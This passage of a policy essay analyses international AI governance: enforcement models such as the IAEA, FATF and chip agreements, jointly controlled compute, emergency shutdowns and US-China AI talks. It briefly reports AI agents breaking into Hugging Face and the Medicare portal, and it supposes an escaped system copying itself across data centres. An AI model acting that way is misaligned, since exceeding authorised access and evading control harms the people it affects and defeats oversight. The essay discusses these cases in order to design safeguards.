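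Partial reassurance might still prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 40% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then destroy its rivals. The combined risk is 10%. If the rival considers a preventive war as bad as an 8% risk of destruction, it attacks. If pledges, technical limits and inspections together lowered the last estimate to 30%, the combined risk would fall to 6%, and the rival would do better to wait.

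## Who would set the rules and act against a violator

If inspectors find that a state has broken an AI agreement, somebody still has to declare the violation and respond to it. Both steps are demanding under collective security, because the members have to agree on who broke the rule and then act against that state even if they lose trade or a friendship as a result.

The states best able to break an important AI rule are also very powerful. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most other countries lack the computing power to train a frontier model, so it would matter little if they ignored a limit on such models.

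### Judging a great power

In October 1931, after Japanese troops moved into the Chinese region of Manchuria, the Council of the League of Nations voted 13 to 1 for a resolution setting a deadline for their withdrawal. Japan cast the only vote against, which defeated the resolution because the Council needed unanimity. The League's Assembly condemned the occupation in 1933 but imposed no sanctions, and Japan left the League.

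League of Nations members imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, but they left out oil, which the Italian army badly needed. Britain and France still hoped for Italy's help against Germany. The United States had never joined the League and could have sold Italy the oil anyway. An AI agreement could fail similarly if its members sanctioned a violator but were unwilling to ban chip sales to it.

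The United States and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council, so each could veto a penalty against itself. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or force. The Council could still act against a smaller state or a criminal group if the permanent members agreed, as they did on sanctions against North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006.

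States have sometimes named a violator without the UN Security Council. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an international inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following year, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to let the organisation identify the culprits, and it later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. The organisation could suspend some of Syria's membership rights but could not force it to comply. An AI body could likewise decide by majority vote whether a state had broken the rules, but any serious penalty would have to come from individual states.

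### An inspecting agency and a bargain over chips

Belfield bases his proposed International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. The IAEA sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The AI agency would do the equivalent for frontier AI. By helping countries with skills and computing power, it would give those without frontier developers a reason to join.

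Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of joint work by national AI safety institutes, with inspections of data centres coming last. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. The IAEA now has 178 member states. Belfield thinks the AI institutions could take years or decades to build.

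When the IAEA finds a violation, its board can withhold technical help, suspend a member's privileges and report the case to the Security Council, but it cannot impose sanctions. The agency also depends on access that states have agreed to give. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq pursued a secret bomb programme. In 1993 the agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, which did not impose sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

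The nuclear system has another weakness as a model for AI. The treaty doesn't oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept IAEA inspections, though each allows some. The inspections are mainly meant to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A similar AI agency would watch newcomers more closely than the United States and China, where companies build nearly all the frontier models.

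Belfield proposes a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, to supply the missing penalty. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the AI agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Stockpiling chips would not protect a country for long, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

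The agreement would need only a few members at first. Many steps in making advanced AI chips have 1 to 3 suppliers, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59. The critical chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The threat of losing chips would put strong pressure on a country that imports many of them, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Belfield worries that a country might attract developers by becoming a "compute haven" with weak rules, much as others have become tax havens. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to attract developers.

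The threat is weaker against China, because US export controls already limit its access to the best chips. The agreement would instead have to reward China with more chip sales once the agency had verified its compliance. Belfield considers this fairer to China than the existing controls, but he expects the agency to start without China because of the wider rivalry, Chinese anger at the controls and fears of espionage. The agreement would restrain the United States least, since US companies design most of the chips.

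### Grading governments instead of companies

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in Fortune (2026) that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. She prefers the model of finance, in which competing banks follow common rules against crime. In response to this type of objection, Belfield points out that inspectors can still find the equipment that trains a frontier model, though they cannot learn from this how carefully the company tests the model.

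The body behind the financial rules is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries created it at their Paris summit in 1989, with a short paragraph in a declaration instead of a treaty. LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* lists its original members as the G7, the European Commission and eight other countries, or 16 in all. It influences governments in five steps:

1. The members agree on standards. They published 40 recommendations on money laundering in 1990. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 they added eight on terrorist financing, according to a history by the FATF itself.
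2. Each country writes the standards into its own law.
3. Experts from other countries review the law and how well officials apply it.
4. The FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list".
5. Members require their banks to examine dealings with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business there.

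The FATF now has 40 members, including every major financial centre, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Countries outside it take part through regional groups, as the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force* explains. The Asia-Pacific group includes Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. This flexibility would be useful for an AI agreement because, as Scher and colleagues point out, any such agreement has to address Taiwan, home to the leading maker of AI chips.

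In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026), a researcher at Oxford University, proposes a similar body for AI. Leaders or ministers would found it by declaration, which he thinks they could do within months. Its members could agree to ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require outside monitoring of developers, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.

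The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. Members could then refuse AI products whose supply chains run through a poorly regulated country, and stop exporting chips, cloud computing and the most capable models to that country. Officials could find out whether the United States requires developers to report incidents, for example, by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending foreign inspectors into American companies. Trager proposes checking compliance using data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, and through agreements under which the developers share information directly.

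### What listing has achieved

Research suggests that the FATF's lists change countries' laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were more likely to adopt laws on terrorist financing that met the FATF's standards, partly because banks reacted to the list. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

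There is much less evidence that the laws reduce crime. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. His estimate is rough because criminals hide their income, and it cannot include crimes that the rules deterred. The rules have also led banks to close the accounts of charities and of customers in poor countries to avoid risk, and some governments have used the rules against civil society groups. Under similar rules for AI, cloud companies might stop serving everyone in a listed country, including its hospitals and safety researchers.

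A listing body for AI could therefore persuade many countries to pass laws without making models much safer. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that countries apply the FATF's standards with varying effectiveness, and warns that criminals could use AI to find and exploit the weakest jurisdictions. A developer could likewise move to the certified country with the weakest enforcement. To prevent this, Trager's body would have to judge enforcement as well as laws, and for that it would need reliable evidence from inside companies. It would also need a common measure of danger. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark.

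### Listing a country that others depend on

The FATF has been less effective with powerful countries. In 2016 it judged the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not list it. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fill the gap, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few members can prevent a listing. Listing apparently worked better when Russia wanted to join the FATF, which listed it in 2000 and admitted it in 2003 after it reformed its laws.

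In the two-state game described earlier, a penalty deters a state from racing alone if dF is greater than 1, where d is the chance that others detect the violation and F is the penalty. Suppose the penalty is a loss of trade, and the states that take part account for only a share s of that trade. The condition becomes

dsF > 1.

With d = 0.5 and F = 5, the penalty works only if s is above 0.4, so even a good chance of detection is of little use if the violator's main trading partners don't take part.

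Trager lists goods that states could withhold, including Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chipmaking materials. The American AI industry depends on these too, so in principle its suppliers could severely penalize even the United States. But most of them rely on American military protection. The Dutch company ASML also gets the light source for its most advanced machines from San Diego. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A supplier that acted against the United States would suffer a large loss, while the whole world would share the benefit, so each supplier would prefer the others to go first.

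Listing might influence Washington more slowly, if American companies that sell abroad pressed Congress to pass the laws needed for certification. Trager expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. This is plausible for inexpensive rules such as incident reporting, but less so for strict limits on AI that builds its own successors, because either government might give up foreign sales to avoid falling behind.

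### Closing a shared market

Middle powers could also put pressure on developers. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union grant access to their combined markets only to developers that submit their models to safety testing before release and accept independent audits. This would not require the agreement of the US or Chinese government.

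The EU AI Act already applies to American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, but a larger group of countries would have more influence. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales, 30% of them in the group's countries, would lose $15 billion a year if it were excluded, so it would have a strong reason to accept any test that cost less. A single country that accounted for 2% of those sales could threaten a loss of only $1 billion.

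Excluding a developer would also hurt the group's own businesses. A member that secretly or openly let the developer back in would gain an advantage over the others, so the group would need to agree in advance how long to keep the developer out. Developers may also prefer to stay away for a time, as Apple and Meta did when they withheld AI products from Europe.

Market access gives the group the least influence over models that a developer never sells. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still undergoing tests. The group could require audits of a developer's training and testing before letting the developer sell any model. It could not easily enforce this rule against a developer of open-weight models, because people could download the models from a website abroad.

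LaForge and Orr also want middle powers to pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. Görgen criticised the economists' July 2026 statement because it called for institutions without specifying who would control them or who would pay for the safeguards. The answers affect how independent an AI body could be. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and such a large contributor can pressure an agency by withholding money. A body funded by middle powers would be less vulnerable to US pressure but would have fewer resources.

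More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to prepare a joint safety agenda, with clear limits on frontier development, for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

### Putting computers under joint control

Trade penalties may take effect too slowly. The FATF usually gives a country about a year to correct its faults before grey-listing it, but a government that took over a one-gigawatt data centre could complete a very large training run within days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question the "breakout time" that a state would need to build secret data centres after breaking an agreement. A penalty that takes longer than the breakout time to hurt can still deter a state in advance, but it can't stop one that has already decided to break the agreement.

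States could respond faster if they moved most frontier computing to a few sites that they guarded together. MIRI's draft treaty includes part of this design. For a training run between the treaty's two thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only techniques on an approved list. A country that discovered a run above the permitted limits would have to report and halt it.

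Under the draft, either country's refusal prevents the training run, whereas in the Security Council one permanent member's veto prevents action against a violator.

If more countries shared the sites, they would need a voting rule for halting work. Suppose five states vote on whether to halt a project that belongs to one of them, and the accused state always votes against. If the project breaks the rules, each of the other four votes to halt it with a probability of 80%. If it doesn't, each makes a mistake and votes to halt it with a probability of 10%. If they vote independently, the results are:

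| Votes needed to halt the project | Chance of halting a real violation | Chance of halting a permitted project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 82% | 0.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 5% |

Real governments would not vote independently, and two rivals might vote to halt a harmless project because it was ahead of their own. A low voting threshold is therefore safer for a halt of a few days while inspectors examine the work than for a permanent ban.

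The voters also need a way to carry out their decision. Belfield describes a chip with an additional processor that requires a digital certificate, regularly renewed by another party. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops working. He discusses this mainly as a defence against smuggling, but several states could jointly control the certificates for a shared site. The host government could still seize the site and try to remove the feature, but its engineers would need time to do so, which would lengthen the breakout time.

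Some proposals would have states build advanced AI together as well as monitor it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. Compared with a project under the United Nations, it would be easier to set up and less exposed to Security Council deadlock, but it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to racing or conflict. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, followed in the last stage by agreements with adversaries. Such a project would have fewer competitors to race against, but it would come closer to the monopoly on development that critics of a global authority fear.

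| Design | Likely first members | Main power | Speed of creation | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting agency with a chips agreement (Belfield) | United States and allies | Checks companies and data centres | Years or decades | Loss of advanced chips |
| Standards body (Trager) | States willing to sign a declaration | Grades national laws and regulators | Months | Public listing and trade limits |
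| Conditional market access (LaForge and Orr) | Middle powers | Requires tests and audits | As fast as members can pass similar laws | Exclusion from their markets |
| Jointly controlled computing sites | States with frontier developers or chip factories | Approves and halts training runs | Probably slowest, since states must give up sole control | Switching off chips |

These designs could develop together. Trager's body could start by comparing laws, middle powers could use its certificates to decide whom to admit to their markets, and inspections could follow once governments trusted the methods. Competition between institutions is a danger, though, because a country that failed one certifying body's review could seek approval from another. OpenAI supports a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).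 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China wants to build an alternative structure, while a United Nations forum on AI is also making progress.

### Helping each other in an emergency

A state whose developer has lost control of an AI system may need help more than punishment, and rivals can offer help without first agreeing on who is guilty. International agreements on nuclear accidents provide a precedent. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. That September, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one requiring states to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders and the other setting out how states can request and provide assistance.

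There is no comparable convention for AI. A useful early warning would have to specify which systems an AI agent had reached, what the agent could do and how other countries could recognise it. The warning should be due when a developer has good reason to suspect a problem, because waiting for confirmation could add weeks to delays like the one in the Medicare case. Governments will report less if a report leads directly to sanctions. International rules on air accidents deal with this problem by separating safety investigations, which aim to prevent future crashes, from decisions about blame.

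A crisis line would let one government tell another that an attack on its networks came from runaway agents rather than its armed forces. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. A line is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. The other side must also be able to check the explanation, so the caller should be ready to send technical records. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend regular exchanges between experts on testing and risk assessment. Experts who knew one another's methods could judge such records more quickly.

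The affected country might need help from the developer's engineers, who are best placed to identify the developer's agents, cancel their access and stop any copies on its computers. A small country might also need foreign specialists and tools to repair its networks. It may hesitate to let foreigners into a hospital system or power grid during a crisis, so governments should agree on the terms of access beforehand.

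The most drastic measure is to shut down computers in many countries at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work internationally. Scher and Thiergart note that cutting the power to AI chips is technically trivial but could do serious damage if the chips support valuable businesses or critical services. Governments would therefore need to decide in advance which services to keep running, who could order a shutdown, and on what evidence.

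The participating countries would also have to practise shutting down their data centres. Suppose an escaped system has copied itself to data centres in 20 countries, each of which has an independent 95% chance of shutting its centres down in time. The chance that all 20 succeed is 36%. If exercises raised each country's chance to 99%, the combined chance would be 82%. A country that kept its chips running while its rivals' chips were idle could gain an advantage, so the participants would need to monitor one another's power use during the shutdown and agree on when everyone could restart.

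## Whether the United States and China will take part

A crisis line or a plan for joint shutdowns is of little use unless both the United States and China take part. Some evidence of their willingness is public, because the two governments have held talks on AI since 2024 and each has published its own account of the results. So far they have promised to keep talking and stated some principles, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on its developers that the other could verify.

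### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The understanding is political and has no inspections, and either side could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

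Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had met for this dialogue by 24 September.

The second meeting, in Washington that week, produced the two commitments that both governments have put in writing. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives nearly the same terms but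 calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, an agreement that Xinhua's list does not mention.

The name matters little, but the two governments' accounts have differed on more serious matters. After the May meeting, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). A commitment that both governments report is therefore better evidence than one that only Washington reports.

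The main result of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, does poorly on this test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone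 would monitor compliance. The 2024 understanding covers less, but its wording is clearer and both sides published it.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes a speech in Shenzhen that week in which he had called AI almost entirely positive and said he would not permit "globalist" regulation of it. The two statements are compatible if he objects to regulation by a world body but would accept a deal with China.

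### What the incident channel still needs

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. It is not clear whether the exchange on testing has begun. Veja reported that officials still had to settle the details of the channel when the leaders met in Shenzhen.

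The United States and China would have to agree on which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's condition but not Chan's.

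Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law that does this for AI, and California's law did not apply to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. China has had national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, though they do not cover every way an AI system could fail. Washington could therefore keep its promise in good faith and still send no warning, because the company had not reported the incident. A binding domestic reporting rule would make even this modest agreement work better.

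A government might also know about an incident and keep quiet. Suppose each country has one incident in every round. A warning costs the sender c = 1 in embarrassment and exposed secrets, and saves the receiver v = 4. If both countries always warn each other, each gains 3 per round. A country that conceals an incident saves 1, but the other then stops sending warnings, so it loses 3 in every later round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and honesty pays when

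3δ/(1 − δ) > 1,

or δ > 1/4. In general the condition is δ > c/v. If a warning cost the sender 3 instead of 1, δ would have to exceed 3/4. This supports Triolo's view that the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The calculation also assumes that concealment eventually comes to light, which is more likely for an attack on a hospital than for an accident inside a laboratory.

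### The wider international record

Both countries also take part in larger international efforts on AI, but almost none of these creates a legal duty for either of them.

| Forum | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against appointing the panel's members | Supports both | None |
| UN Security Council | Permanent member with a veto | Permanent member with a veto | Can bind all states, but a briefing creates no duties |
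| AI summits since 2023 | Backed the declarations at Bletchley and Delhi, refused in Paris | Backed all three | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a sponsor | Proposed it in 2025 | None for states that do not join |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Has not signed | Binds states that ratify it |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence on non-military AI, and governments discuss it at the dialogue. Neither body can make rules. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council in September 2026, but any binding Council decision on AI would need the consent of both the United States and China.

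At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits focused more on economic opportunity. The United States refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration but endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later. Governments will have another chance to sign a declaration at the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, but signing will not oblige them to do anything.

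China's proposed organisation would coordinate rules and help developing countries obtain AI. Roytburg describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. The proposal shows that China wants a leading role in AI governance, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty among these efforts. It opened for signature in September 2024. Even a country that ratified it would take on few duties relevant to frontier risks, because the convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. The United States signed it during Biden's presidency, and ratification would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

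### Chips and distrust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported.

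Bessent insists that competition over chips does not affect the understanding on military AI. That is plausible, since a rule on who approves an attack does not depend on who has more computing power. But the competition makes a larger bargain harder to reach. Under the proposed chips agreement, China would accept inspections in exchange for access to better chips. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips. If Chinese companies learn to do without American chips, the offer will become less attractive each year. But the low orders may only mean that China wants better chips than the H200.

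The two governments also disagree about what they have promised each other more generally. In May both adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Beijing takes this to include keeping competition within "proper limits", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. China could therefore argue that new chip controls break the spirit of an agreement that Washington thinks it is keeping.

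Spying allegations have added to the distrust. US officials have accused China of stealing American AI technology, and the Chinese government has denied such accusations.

### How rivals limited other dangers

Rivals have sometimes limited a danger together despite distrusting each other. The history of nuclear arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and biological weapons suggests which circumstances help them do so.

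**Nuclear arms.** The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders. The following year the two countries banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1972 they froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads, which were hidden from view. The Soviet Union by then had more of these launchers than the United States, so the freeze did not keep it behind.

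A companion treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the treaty prohibited. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

China never joined these treaties, arguing that the United States and Russia should shrink their larger arsenals first. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ.

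In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Cutting CFCs was therefore its best choice whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

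Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. In 1990 its members also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and China joined the protocol in 1991.

Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, were rising again. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal production, and emissions fell sharply.

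The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and stockpiling these weapons but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long believed the Americans were running a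 secret programme too. Without inspections, Soviet scientists had no way to learn that this was false.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. Inspections of AI developers would raise the same objection.

| Condition | Nuclear arms | Ozone | Biological weapons | Frontier AI in 2026 |
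|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Strong after 1962 | Strong once scientists had found the ozone hole | Weak, since Soviet leaders still wanted the weapons | Present but uneven |
| Observable behaviour | Satellites could count launchers | Instruments could measure emissions | Poor, since similar equipment makes vaccines | Good for large data centres, poor for what they compute |
| Cheap substitutes | Smaller arsenals could still deter | Other chemicals | Nuclear weapons, in the American view | Human approval of launches; none for more capable AI |
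| Few parties | Two superpowers | A handful of large producers at first | Two large programmes, but many capable laboratories | Two leading states, but their models spread |

Three cases cannot prove that these four conditions cause agreements to succeed. In 1972, American advantages in bombers and warheads offset the Soviet lead in launchers, and that rough balance may have mattered as much as any of the four conditions. But the comparison suggests that the Soviet Union gave up the radar because American satellites could see it, and kept the biological weapons because the programme was hidden in buildings that could pass for vaccine plants.

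### Which conditions hold for AI

Shared fear of AI is growing but is still much weaker than the fear that followed the Cuban missile crisis. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control and told Trump that they could jointly prevent its misuse. Trump announced joint guardrails while technology outages in the United States were causing him political trouble. But the known harm from runaway agents has been modest, and neither leader talks as though he fears AI more than losing the race.

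Cooperation is easier for now because only two countries, the United States and China, hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. This advantage will weaken if open-weight models continue to match the leading models within months.

The other two conditions depend on the rule. Human control of nuclear weapons is an unusually easy case. Suppose that letting an AI system order a launch would save a few minutes, which a government values at b, and would add a probability r of a mistaken launch costing L. The government should keep a human in charge if

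rL > b.

If L is a million times b, a risk of more than one in a million is enough to give a state reason to keep the rule. The formula does not include the rival's choice, so the rule is largely self-enforcing, meaning that a state has reason to keep it even without inspections or penalties. A government could still abandon the rule if it came to fear that an attack would destroy its command centres before anyone could respond, because b would then be much larger.

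Bessent's broader rule on military operations is less likely to hold. A few seconds can decide a fight between drones, so b is larger, and a mistake would usually do far less harm than a nuclear launch. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an officer considered a target or merely pressed a button.

An agreement to share incident warnings is less reliably self-enforcing, but each side can reward the other's warnings by sharing its own. Exchanging testing methods is also fairly safe, as long as the experts leave out the most effective attacks.

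Pacing satisfies the fewest conditions. It has no easy substitute, because countries want the very capability they would be giving up. Other countries can only partly observe a large training run, and one that stays secret could be decisive. China would also have to accept a limit while it is behind, which the Soviet Union did not do in 1972 and which China has refused to do with nuclear weapons. A limit that let China catch up might satisfy Beijing, but the US government wants to keep its lead.

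Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is sceptical in VOA's report. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Sceptics can also point out that the November promises added no published rules. Optimists think the talks matter even before they produce rules. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the May meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic, and by the end of September both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Washington and Moscow also began with communication, agreeing to set up their direct line in June 1963 before signing the test ban that August.

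The sceptics have the better case on pacing, while the optimists have the better case on narrow rules that each side would want to keep anyway. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. A serious accident could make stricter limits possible, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but governments would still need working verification methods then. Neither country would have to slow down to develop those methods now.

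Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments publish the same list of reportable incidents and require their companies to report them, outsiders will be able to compare the channel's rules with what happens. Another general statement about human control would be much weaker evidence that either country is ready to accept limits.
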